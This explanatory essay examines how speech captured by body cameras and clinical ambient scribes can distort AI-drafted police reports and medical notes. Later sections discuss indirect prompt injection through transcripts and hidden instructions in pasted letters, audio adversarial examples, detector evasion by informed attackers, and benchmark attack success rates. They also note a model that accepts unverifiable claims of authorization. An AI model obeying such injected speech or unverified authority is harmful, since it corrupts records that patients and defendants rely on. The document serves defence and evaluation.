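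Officers can also narrate while preparing the draft. This deserves more suspicion than narration at the scene, because by then they know what the search found and what the suspect is accused of. Nobody else is listening, and the camera isn't running. Axon tells officers to treat these remarks as an informal memo "for your eyes only", which the software will polish and work into the narrative.

Axon doesn't store the officer's narration. Its audit trail records that an officer narrated, but not what they said. If a department allows it, officers can even generate a whole draft from narration without selecting any recording, which makes the officer the only speaker. An officer who wanted to insert a false justification would find it simpler to narrate it than to act it out for the camera at the scene. Officers could always type one into the finished report, but now the tool can write it in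 the same smooth prose as the sentences drawn from the recording.

Stanley proposes a version of narration that would avoid much of this. Officers would record a spoken account of the incident, software would transcribe and lightly tidy it, and the department would keep the audio with the report. The officer could still lie, but it would be clear who had said what, and the account would come from memory instead of a summary of the footage. Axon already has most of the technology, and the main change would be to keep the recording.

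Draft One now prompts officers to explain why they took an action. This can bring out a true reason that an officer forgot to mention, but it can also lead them to supply one they didn't have. According to Stanley, Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, argues that having to write down reasons for a stop or search reminds police of the limits on their power. Officers still have to think about their reasons when they answer a prompt, but they may not when they approve a ready-made paragraph.

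### Suspects

A suspect could try to influence the report by talking so much that an awkward admission gets lost, or by repeating that they aren't resisting, for the same reason an officer might shout that they are. Some of this would distort the report, and some would be the suspect making sure their side is on record.

An officer's review is a strong check on suspects who speak dishonestly to influence the report. The officer was present, often believes that the suspect did it, and can delete a sentence that makes the suspect look better than the facts allow. Review does much less to protect suspects from the officer, who can also delete true sentences in the suspect's favor.

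A suspect's lie is recorded in their own voice, and if the draft attributes it to them, other evidence such as a breath test can contradict it. To gain more from the lie, the suspect would need the software to drop the attribution or assign the words to someone else, and they can't control either by talking.

Speech recognition errors are likely to hurt suspects more often than they help them. Stanley cites studies that found much worse transcription of African American English, and notes that errors in interpreting it have hurt people legally. If the software garbles a suspect's explanation, the draft may include the officer's questions in full but almost nothing of the suspect's answers.

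### Witnesses

Witnesses can put a false claim into a report more easily than suspects can, because the officer often has nothing to compare it with. An officer who arrives after a crash didn't see who ran the red light, and the body camera shows only two damaged cars and several people talking. If a driver's friend falsely blames the other car, neither the officer's memory nor the video can contradict the claim.

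A human-written report has the same weakness, and the usual protection is to attribute the claim to a named witness. The additional risk comes from merging several people's statements into one story. If the friend speaks at length and a stranger at the bus stop says only that she isn't sure, the narrative could follow the friend's version throughout. Stanley cites customer reports that Draft One does worse with traffic accidents and longer interviews, which both involve a lot of witness speech, but those reports concern errors, not manipulation.

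### Bystanders

Bystanders have the least reliable way of getting their words into the report, because other voices may drown them out. They might still want to protect a friend or accuse an officer they dislike. The frog draft suggests that speech can end up in the narrative even if the speaker isn't involved in the incident, and Gilmore's report suggests that a stray remark can end up there even if the officer didn't notice it.

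An officer who finds an unfamiliar statement in the draft has to decide whether it came from a witness, a passer-by or a radio. Draft One can show the recording and transcript beside the draft, so the officer can look for the statement and listen to it. But some users may be unable to play the recording, because when a department creates a new user role, Axon's default settings give that role access to transcripts and Draft One but not to video playback. An administrator can change this, and many presumably do.

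The body camera recording is more useful for checking a report later than for checking it immediately. A defense lawyer who plays it will hear that the threat in the report came from a man across the street, or from a film. But someone has to suspect the report's wording first, and they have little reason to if it is plausible.

FOX 13, the Park Record, Murphy and O'Brien, EFF and Stanley do not describe any case in which a suspect, witness or bystander deliberately changed an AI-drafted report by speaking. The examples from named police sources were accidental, and those about dishonest officers are hypothetical.

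### Why "he said" matters

Ferguson told Murphy and O'Brien that a police report helps to determine whether an officer's suspicion "justifies someone's loss of liberty". It is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees, especially for misdemeanors. Stanley, drawing on Ferguson's law review article, writes that in minor cases the report is often all that prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges have, apart from the defendant's own account, when they decide on charges, plea bargains and sentences.

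Suppose a neighbor tells an officer that a man called Dean kicked a parked car. The report could read "the neighbor said Dean kicked the car" or just "Dean kicked the car". A prosecutor who reads the attributed version knows that the case rests on one person's account. Before charging Dean, she might ask where the neighbor was standing, or whether the two men have been arguing about parking. If she reads the unattributed version, she has no reason to ask and may think the officer saw the kick.

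The difference also matters if the prosecutor offers Dean a small fine in return for a guilty plea. If the report attributes the claim to the neighbor, Dean's lawyer can consider whether the neighbor is believable and would turn up to testify. Without the attribution, the evidence looks stronger than it is, and Dean may take the fine. If he does, there is no trial, so nobody questions the neighbor or discovers that the report left out "said."

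Errors in speaker labelling can do even more damage. If the transcript attributes the neighbor's words to Dean, or turns Dean's astonished "I kicked the car?" into a statement, the report contains a confession he didn't make. The officer who was there ought to catch that, but a prosecutor has to rely on the officer having done so.

By default, Axon disables Draft One for felonies and for any incident that ends in an arrest, and Oklahoma City followed a similar rule. This keeps AI drafts out of the cases with the longest sentences. It still allows them in minor cases, where, if Ferguson is right, people are least likely to have anything besides the report to rely on. But Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying in 2024 that most agencies then using the product used it on all incidents.

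Defense lawyers can still check the report against the footage. The Utah defense lawyers' director told the Park Record that it would be "unethical" for a defense attorney to take an AI-drafted report at face value, so lawyers will have to watch the video in more and more cases to verify basic details. Watching it would catch a missing "he said", but it would also take hours that overworked public defenders may not have for a minor case such as a dented car.

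## Clinical notes drafted from consultations

A clinical note shows where a statement came from partly by the section it appears in. Notes commonly follow the SOAP format, named after its four sections, as Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*. An invented visit about a fever might produce these entries:

| Section | What belongs there | Example |
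|---|---|---|
| Subjective (history) | What the patient reports | Says temperature was 39°C at home |
| Objective (examination) | What the clinician observes or measures | Temperature 36.8°C, throat normal |
| Assessment | The clinician's interpretation | Probable viral infection |
| Plan | Treatment decisions and next steps | Rest and fluids, return in three days if no better |

### How a claim changes sections

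People don't talk in the order that a clinical note follows. A patient may mention a new symptom during the examination and ask about their tablets on the way out, so the drafting model has to work out where each statement belongs. The words "it's red and swollen" are an examination finding if a doctor says them while looking at a knee, but history if a patient says them over the telephone. The model has to use the speaker label and the rest of the conversation to tell which applies.

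When a patient's statement is recorded in the examination section instead of the history section, it looks like a doctor's finding rather than a claim that a doctor may want to check. The next doctor then has less reason to repeat the examination, and an insurer or benefits assessor may give the statement more weight because it seems to come from a professional who examined the patient.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the scribe listed a temperature that a patient had taken at home among the clinician's measurements. The scribe also changed the value to 13.7°C, which is implausible enough for most readers to notice. If it had written 39°C, nothing in the note would have suggested that the clinician hadn't taken the reading.

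### The August 2026 census

The example comes from a study in which Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes. In 57 of the consultations, real UK clinicians saw actors playing patients, and another 45 were simulated US clinic visits. The researchers wrote the remaining 40, including 30 with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Nobody in the consultations was trying to deceive the scribe, so the study measures ordinary errors.

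The scribes produced 565 notes, with one scribe writing two versions of each. AI models then did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the notes in twelve passes, eleven of them each limited to one known type of mistake, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. It rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then checked each of these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend the note. A third model settled disagreements.

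This left 618 verified findings, with at least one in 177 notes (31.3%; 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Different passes sometimes found the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. In one note, a skin cream became an antihistamine tablet. In another, the answer a patient with chest pain gave about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that entry might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

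The scribes had no access to patient records, so they lacked some information a hospital's system would often supply. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with a verified error falls to 24.8%.

The result also depends on the mix of consultations. The share was 43.4% for the UK recordings, 28.3% for the US ones, and below 20% for those the researchers wrote, so the deliberately difficult scenarios did not inflate the total. The share ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three scribes, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them, partly because one received transcripts and the other two audio.

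All of this work took place at Composo, which builds commercial AI evaluation tools and so has an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. However, its staff used none of their commercial products in the measurements, and they released their prompts, verdicts and software.

### Telephone examinations and a withdrawn splint

The clearest cases of scribes recording a patient's history as examination findings come from telephone calls. Two of the three scribes wrote up calls as though the clinician had examined the patient. In one call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't, but the draft still has a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash.

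The 42 findings of this type represent about 13 distinct errors in ten consultations. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the other consultations took place remotely, so they can't say what proportion of telephone calls go wrong in this way.

A competent human note-taker would have written that the patient described a rash and that the clinician couldn't examine it. The difference matters even if the patient was honest, because people often misjudge their own rashes, and a clinician who reads the note later might not realize that nobody with medical training has seen this one.

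In another consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb spica, a type of splint, but immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two scribes recorded the splint as the treatment given. The drafting model treated a suggestion that the clinician had made and then withdrawn as a final decision, which a human who heard the correction would be unlikely to do. All 11 findings of this type come from this consultation, so they don't show how often scribes miss a spoken correction.

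### How the standard of review changes the count

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the instructions they gave the reviewing models. They had Claude Opus 5 review about a fifth of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, a second time under a more lenient instruction. This instruction told it to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want to correct the note, even for something minor. The model, notes and transcripts stayed the same.

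| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors verified | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction therefore raised the share of notes with an error from just over a quarter to nearly all. The 31.3% figure includes only notes with an error that a determined defender of the note can't explain away. A hospital should expect a much higher share of drafts to need some correction.

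The effect was especially large for text under the wrong heading, where the strict review verified 4.3% of candidates and the lenient review 88.5%. A strict reviewer can usually find some defense of a misplaced sentence, but a sentence's position in the note is what distinguishes a patient's claim from a doctor's finding. The census may therefore miss many of the less obvious cases in which a claim moved into a more authoritative section.

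Human checks don't show which standard is right. A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 of the rejected candidates the researchers had mixed in. Either the strict review rejected real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

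### Why counting sentences gives lower rates

An earlier study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), reported much lower numbers. It comes from a team at Tortus AI, which makes a scribe. Fox and colleagues describe it as the largest sentence-by-sentence check of notes written by language models. Fifty doctors examined 12,999 note sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The notes also omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

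These figures don't necessarily conflict with the census, because a note contains many sentences and one bad sentence is enough to count against it. If a note has 25 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁵ ≈ 0.31.

That is close to the census's 31.3% only by coincidence. Real errors cluster, so the true share of affected notes would be lower than this calculation suggests. In the census, most notes had no verified findings and one had 18. The census counted omissions and wrong details as well as inventions, and used AI reviewers instead of doctors. The calculation shows only that a rate that sounds negligible per sentence can be substantial per note.

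The omission rate uses another denominator, the number of sentences in the transcript. In a consultation with 150 spoken sentences, an omission rate of 3.45% would mean that about five were missing from the note. Whether that matters depends on their content, since a missing drug allergy is more serious than a missing remark about traffic.

Studies that count the same way can get similar results. Doctors at UC Davis Health reviewed 356 notes that a scribe had drafted from their own visits with real patients and found accidental omissions in 18% of them, compared with 15.4% in the census. According to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), the UC Davis doctors judged that 19 of the notes (5.3%) contained an error that posed a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected.

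None of these rates shows whether AI scribes make more errors than clinicians do, which would require comparing them with human-written notes of the same visits. Fox and colleagues had no such notes, but they cite two studies that made the comparison. In one, by a scribe vendor, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' own. In the other, blinded raters compared notes from eleven AI scribes and eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases, and the human notes scored higher on every measure of quality.

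### From accidental errors to deliberate influence

Scribes can write things that nobody said or meant, but it is much less clear that a speaker can control what those things will be. The patient whose ibuprofen was recorded as nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, did nothing to cause the error and could not have predicted it. SmarterArticles reports that when Ontario's auditor general examined tests of 20 approved scribes on simulated consultations, 12 had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed and nine had invented information such as referrals. Someone who wanted a particular drug in the record could not rely on such errors.

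The census offers some evidence of how unpredictable the scribes' errors are. Fox and colleagues sorted the errors into eleven broad types and checked how often more than one scribe made the same type of error on the same consultation. Of the 330 combinations of consultation and error type, only 45 (13.6%) involved two or more scribes. The researchers don't have a baseline for how often this would happen by chance. Still, a speaker who doesn't know which scribe is running would have little idea what it was likely to get wrong.

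Some errors recur predictably within one product. Only one of the scribes repeatedly left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated aloud. It did so in 22 consultations and with both of its note templates. Someone who used that scribe every day could learn to expect the omission, but in practice that person would be the clinician, who can already edit the note.

Researchers could measure deliberate influence by changing one speaker's words in an otherwise identical consultation, as in the proposed test of salience cues in meetings, and then checking the resulting notes with the census's published method.

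### Patients who want something from the note

Suppose a man with back pain wants a certificate for time off work. He tells his doctor that he can't sit for more than ten minutes, then sits comfortably through a twenty-minute appointment. A careful doctor writing the note would include both his claim and the fact that he sat comfortably. A scribe that works from audio would record only the claim, unless the doctor said aloud how long the man had been sitting.

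Most doctors would find it awkward to tell a patient that he "sat comfortably throughout" or that they suspect he is exaggerating. It is much easier to type such remarks after he has left. Hossain and colleagues note that clinicians often document information that nobody stated during the recorded visit, which a system listening to the audio could not have captured. Even a draft that accurately reflects the recording can therefore favor the patient's account, because nobody spoke the evidence against it aloud.

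This probably gives a dishonest patient a more dependable advantage than any of the errors in the census. It requires no special phrasing and works even when every part of the scribe functions correctly. The doctor can remove the advantage by adding a sentence before signing, but a doctor who adopted the scribe to avoid typing may be less likely to do so.

The patient would gain more if the draft moved his claim from the history to the examination section. "Reports that he cannot sit for more than ten minutes" is an accurate history, but "Unable to sit for more than ten minutes" in the examination section would suggest that the doctor had tested him. The telephone cases show that scribes can make this kind of change, but not that he could cause it by insisting or repeating himself.

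Errors can also hurt a patient with a legitimate claim. The census includes 16 findings, from eight consultations, in which scribes left out advice about staying off work or a plan for a sick note. In another note, the scribe recorded that a patient had no swelling or redness, although the patient had reported inflamed knees and the clinician had found both. Other notes contained symptoms nobody had mentioned, such as trouble sleeping, which might help a benefits claim the patient never intended to make.

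A patient who wants a drug still needs the doctor to agree to prescribe it, so the note matters more at the next appointment. In 14 findings from four consultations, scribes turned options that the clinician had only discussed into prescriptions or orders. In one case, the clinician offered a patient a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed. If the same thing happened with a strong painkiller that the doctor had considered and rejected, another doctor might continue it because of the entry. A doctor who checked the pharmacy's record would see that nobody had issued it.

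NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns about a related mistake, in which the software treats a patient's hypothetical statement as a confirmed diagnosis. For example, a patient might ask whether her headaches could be a tumor, without intending to influence what goes in her record. A human note-taker would write that she was worried about a tumor, which is useful for the doctor to know.

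Some claims would have the same effect whether a person or an AI scribe wrote the note. Doctors usually record allergies on the patient's word, so a patient who falsely says that one painkiller gives her a rash will probably have that allergy on her record either way.

### Companions who speak for the patient

A companion is often the best source of information. A man with dementia may not remember his falls, and a parent has to describe a baby's symptoms. A good human-written note records who supplied the information, for example "daughter reports two falls this month; patient does not recall them". The next doctor can then ask the daughter for details, or consider whether she has a reason to exaggerate.

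A companion's report of two falls this month becomes "patient reports two falls" if the speaker label is wrong, or "two falls this month" if the drafting model drops the attribution. Attribution matters most when the patient and companion disagree. Suppose a son says that his mother can no longer manage her money, and she quietly replies that she pays all her own bills. If the microphone misses her reply, the history contains only his view. If the scribe also moves his remark to the assessment section, it seems to be the doctor's opinion, which could later matter in a dispute over her finances.

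There is little evidence that AI scribes mix up speakers when drafting clinical notes. In the census, Fox and colleagues verified 28 of 135 candidate errors that attributed something to the wrong person or source. Their main example is a cancer that the scribe assigned to the patient's mother instead of her maternal grandmother. All 18 findings in that group came from one consultation, and the scribe misidentified who the statement described, not who made it. Stronger evidence that models mix up speakers comes from Lee and colleagues' voice-assistant tests, which did not involve clinical notes.

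NHS England partly addresses this issue by advising buyers to ask whether a scribe can capture relatives and guardians as well as the patient, whether the transcript tags each person's speech, and whether the user can correct a wrong tag. Correct tags would protect the mother in the example only if the microphone picked up her speech and the drafting model kept the tags in the note.

A recording also wouldn't show everything a doctor in the room can see. If a mother looks at her son before every answer, an attentive doctor might ask him to wait outside, then write down why. The recording would contain only her answers and perhaps a pause before each one.

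### Clinicians, wording and the bill

The clinician has the most control over the record because they speak during the visit and edit the draft afterwards. In the United States, payment often depends on what the note says about the visit, so the clinician has an incentive to mention things that justify a higher bill.

Software can connect spoken words directly to billing. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK medicines and medical devices regulator, describes a scribe that matches terms spoken in the consultation to clinical codes and suggests those codes for review. The example doesn't concern payment, but a US product that suggested billing codes in the same way would give a clinician a reason to say the relevant terms aloud. It might also suggest a code for a condition that the clinician mentioned only to rule it out.

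Clinicians can have honest reasons for saying more aloud when they use an AI scribe. A doctor who tells the patient "your lungs sound clear" keeps the patient informed and gives the scribe a finding it would otherwise miss. NHS England suggests training staff on the words they use when dictating. When clinicians say more aloud, their notes may be more complete and so support higher bills for work they had always done but not always written down. A rise in billing after a hospital adopts a scribe would therefore not by itself be evidence of fraud.

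A clinician who says "your lungs sound clear" without listening to them could have typed the same lie directly into the note. Saying it aloud is in some ways riskier, because the patient is there and may wonder why nobody used a stethoscope. If the clinic keeps the recording, the presence or absence of a long silence may also suggest whether the clinician stopped to listen.

The software contributes more when it introduces the false statement itself. In one census example, the clinician asks whether a previous doctor discussed the risks of aspirin, and the scribe records that the patient received this advice during the current visit. In another, the clinician has yet to arrange an ECG, and the scribe records it as done that day. Thirty-two findings, from 11 consultations, were of this second type, in which the scribe recorded planned tests as completed. A bill based on these notes could charge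 for work that was never done, without anyone having lied.

A dishonest clinician could simply leave such a sentence in the note, as an officer might leave a convenient remark in a police report, and blame the scribe if an auditor noticed.

The census can't show how often any of this leads to a wrong bill. Fox and colleagues did not look for errors in drug and code terminology, and they stress that errors they did not look for should not be assumed absent. They themselves ran the consultations through the scribes, so no clinicians with a financial interest in the notes were involved.

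### What health authorities say

In Great Britain, according to the MHRA, a scribe that only transcribes or summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. A scribe is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or if it saves its notes without review and orders tests on its own. The regulator therefore relies on clinicians to catch errors made by ordinary scribes, but the census did not test whether they do.

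*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers findings by Healthwatch England, the national body that represents patients, about scribes mistranscribing drug names and diagnoses. It also reports that 27 scribes are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device.

Other countries have not settled the question either. Fox and colleagues report that Australia's regulator bases its distinction on whether the software produces a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state. The US Food and Drug Administration was still asking for comments on its approach to generative AI in August 2026.

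NHS England's guidance, last updated in July 2026, covers security in more depth than the device rules and names indirect prompt injection as a risk. However, its example is an attacker extracting someone's personal data, not a patient or companion changing a note. NHS England also warns that users, normally clinicians, may give a scribe instructions that take it beyond its intended purpose, and it requires suppliers to add safeguards.

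One of its questions for suppliers, particularly relevant to spoken manipulation, is whether a scribe accepts spoken edits through the same device that records the consultation. The question does not cover whether a patient could make such an edit.

Under the guidance, buyers should also get evidence from suppliers of their error and omission rates. A buyer learns very little from a rate without knowing the standard used to judge the notes. The census results changed so much with the review instruction that two suppliers could report 10% and 80% for notes of the same quality.

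Khozam points out that the NHS's security standards do not yet cover whether the material a model read steered what it wrote. The older standard covers whether an organization kept its data safe, and the newer one covers whether its systems withstood an attack. In Khozam's example, a clinician pastes a referral letter containing hidden instructions into the record, a route similar to the one in the HiddenLayer case. The resulting note could contain an error that nobody notices.

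Khozam doesn't discuss spoken instructions, but the same question applies to transcripts. As of March 2026, Khozam knew of no health system that had published assurance standards treating prompt injection and related AI risks as routine clinical cyber risks.

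## Technical defences in transcription and drafting

A vendor can try to keep unwanted speech out of the transcript, stop the drafting model from mishandling any that gets in, and limit what the software can do with a bad draft. The evidence for these measures is uneven. AI laboratories publish detailed figures on how often their models follow injected instructions, and researchers have tried several detectors for audio generated to fool speech recognition. The case for simpler measures, such as moving the microphone, rests mostly on reasoning about how they work rather than test results.

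### Microphones, tracks and voices

The cheapest defence against background speech is to put the microphone close to the person who matters. If a voice and a television are equally loud at the source, the voice's advantage at the microphone in open air, measured in decibels, is

advantage = 20 log₁₀(distance to television / distance to speaker).

When a phone on a desk records a patient one metre away and a television three metres away, the patient's voice has an advantage of about 9.5 decibels. A clip-on microphone 20 centimetres from the patient's mouth raises this to about 23.5 decibels. Echoes make the real gain smaller, but the television is still much less likely to reach the transcript as clear words. The same goes for computed sound played from a phone across the room. A close microphone does not filter what the patient says, and a relative without one becomes the faintest voice in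 the recording.

If each microphone records to its own track, the software can label speech by track instead of guessing from the voice. This helps prevent mislabelling, which can turn a patient's claim into a doctor's finding. Video calls can already keep each participant's sound separate, although two people sharing a laptop still share a track. In a consulting room, separate tracks require extra equipment and the patient's cooperation. Each microphone also picks up some of the other person's speech, which the software has to remove to avoid transcribing it twice. Audio-language models that merge two speakers into one could instead be trained to tell them apart, but the model Lee and colleagues trained to use voice cues still made mistakes.

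Speaker verification compares a voice with an earlier recording of a known person and accepts it if the similarity is above a threshold. An ambient scribe could use this to decide whose spoken edits to accept, but not to discard everyone except the doctor, because the note needs the patient's answers. The scribe would then delete a sentence if the doctor asked, but keep the same request from a patient in the transcript as an ordinary remark.

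If the threshold for matching the doctor's voice is low, the system may accept a patient who sounds like her or a recording of her voice, but if it is high, the system may reject her when she has a cold. The clinic also has to store voice samples, which are biometric data. A button that the doctor holds down while dictating an edit would provide much of the same protection without voice samples, though the system could still accept speech from anyone else who talked while she held it.

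Software can look for films and broadcasts in two ways. It can match the sound against a library of known recordings, as phone apps do to name a song. This might well have recognized the Disney film in the Utah frog story, but it would miss live news or a message someone recorded at home. It can also look for signs that a sound came from a loudspeaker, such as weak low frequencies. This covers more cases, but it would also flag a telephone interpreter, a daughter on speakerphone or a patient who uses a speech device.

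Removing speech that comes from loudspeakers would usually damage the record more than leaving it in. In a police recording, for example, a threat on a suspect's voicemail could be the most important evidence. A safer design keeps the words and labels them as probably coming from a loudspeaker, so that the drafting model doesn't report them as events.

### Detecting computed sound

One way to catch an audio adversarial example is to transcribe the recording with two different recognizers and compare the results. These examples often fail on a model they weren't made for, as with the bursts that silenced Whisper. An empty transcript next to a full one would be an obvious warning. Audio that garbled both transcripts would probably produce different wrong words in each, which would also show up in the comparison.

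Comparing two recognizers requires transcribing each consultation twice and produces many harmless disagreements. If each recognizer gets 5% of a 1,500-word consultation wrong and their errors never coincide, there are about 150 places to check. A vendor could show the clinician only disagreements about negatives, drug names and numbers. The recognizers should also have different origins, because any trained on Whisper's output may repeat its mistakes.

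No dedicated defence existed for Chen and colleagues' attack on audio-language models, so they adapted several from earlier work and tested them against the sounds they had computed for it.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The model's instructions include examples of attacks | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most of the attack's aims |
| Self-check | The model compares its answer with the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of clean recordings |
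| Masking | Software hides part of the audio and measures how much the output changes | Error rates of 21% to 36% when set to miss attacks and raise false alarms equally often |
| Distortion | Software filters or resamples the audio and measures how much the output changes | Little better than guessing |
| Attention | Software measures how the model divides its attention between the recording and the user's request | Caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of alerts were correct |

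The self-check almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or report that the audio was empty, because such answers don't look malicious. A documentation system would need to catch these failures because they leave gaps in the record. The distortion result is also discouraging, since a little random noise destroyed the basic adversarial examples of 2018.

Only the attention detector looks accurate enough to be useful. When Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about it, the share of attacks it caught fell from 93% to 69%, and 90% of its alerts were correct. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a scribe company may not have if it rents its model from another firm. All five tests used altered audio files, so they don't show how well the detectors would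 work on sound from a loudspeaker in a noisy clinic.

### Marking the transcript as data

Before drafting begins, the software can put markers around the transcript and tell the model to treat everything inside them as material to describe, not instructions to follow. This adds almost no overhead and is meant to stop the model from acting on a spoken instruction.

The best available evidence on the effect of markers comes from the typed editing tests by Panthi and colleagues, where markers helped nearly every model but left some errors. Markers are worth having, but a vendor can't rely on them alone, because labels had little influence in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

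Training can make a model follow the markers more reliably. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to produce malicious instructions, then trains its models to resist them while still finishing the legitimate task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 480 injections succeeded against Astra, compared with one in 27 against Sol.

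Models resist direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the operator, better than indirect ones, which arrive in outside material the model has to process. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks and 3.77% of the indirect ones. Spoken instructions reach the model in a transcript, so they are indirect attacks.

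OpenAI's internal test uses attacks from GPT-Red, which also supplied attacks for training. The results might therefore look better than they would against an unfamiliar attacker, so outside tests are a useful check.

### Outside tests of current models

The main outside tests come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI systems. Dziemian (2026), who works there, reports that 464 people in one contest made more than 272,000 attempts to take over AI agents without the user noticing. Some attempts succeeded against each of the 13 models. The accompanying paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the British and American government institutes that test AI. The laboratories therefore contributed to the study, but they also compete with one another.

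Gray Swan turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these results, which show how often at least one attack succeeded:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not given | 5.9% |
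| Muse Spark | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 43.9% |

GPT-6 Astra came out later. OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra on 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, and 27.0% for Sol. Sol's rate was 20.0% in the other set of results, so the two tests must have differed, and Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Both sets show a clear improvement from one model to the next.

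The choice of test can reverse the ranking. Luna is the weakest model in the table, but it had the lowest failure rate of the three GPT-5.6 models in OpenAI's own indirect test, at 2.94%. A scribe company that relied on a single published score could choose the wrong drafting model.

The number of attempts matters because a determined attacker can try again. If every attack on Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

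1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38.

The measured rate was 20.0%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain scenarios, while others resisted repeated attempts. The average success rate for a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a particular setting, and that setting has to be tested directly.

A patient usually has one consultation and doesn't see the draft, so the figure for one attempt is the closer comparison. An employee who attends the same meeting every week can read each summary and change their approach, so the figure for 15 attempts is closer. Attackers who can adapt to a defence in this way have generally succeeded far more often than tests with fixed attacks suggest.

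Models from late 2025 did worse. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Those figures come from a different Gray Swan test than Opus 5's 0.2%, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much models have improved.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls the model the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it can't verify. This could matter for a scribe even if the model resists obvious injections, because a visitor may say he is the patient's specialist when the transcript contains no proof either way.

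All these results come from text or agent tasks, such as writing code, using software tools or operating a computer, and none of the tests used recorded speech. In OpenAI's account of the Gray Swan test, the attacks aimed at actions such as stealing data or moving money, so a changed sentence in a summary wouldn't have counted as a success. Attacks through speech could succeed less often, since the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested obeyed spoken instructions less often than written ones. But attacks that make small changes of wording could succeed more often, because such changes are less conspicuous than a bank transfer.

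Schneier on Security says prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter there objects that the paper cited as support is about users who talk a model out of its safety rules, and that a model with a different design might keep instructions and data apart. The objection is reasonable, but the models available to a hospital buying an AI scribe now process instructions and data in a single sequence.

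### Facts in fixed fields

A system can use one model to extract facts from the transcript into fixed fields, such as drug, dose and speaker, and a second model to write the note from those fields without seeing the transcript. A dose field that accepts only a number and a unit can't carry an instruction about the rest of the note. A free-text field for symptoms still could, and the first model might obey an instruction in the transcript by leaving something out. Fixed fields also don't prevent a wrong dose from entering the note if the patient misstates it or the speech recognizer transcribes it incorrectly.

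The main drawback is lost information, as research by Hossain and colleagues suggests. They used language models to turn transcripts of 45 rehabilitation sessions into graphs of clinical concepts, each linked to the parts of the conversation that mention it. The graphs contained only 8% to 15% of the concepts in the therapists' own notes. Some of the gap was unavoidable, because the recordings didn't support about half of the claims in those notes. Even so, a note written only from these graphs would leave out a great deal.

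### Attributed speech and source links

Another option is to have the model attribute each statement to its speaker. "Patient reports that he has given up biscuits" is accurate even if the patient is lying. If he asks the doctor to leave out his drinking, the model can record the request, as a careful human might. When the voice is unknown, the model can attribute the statement to an "unidentified speaker" instead of recording it as an event.

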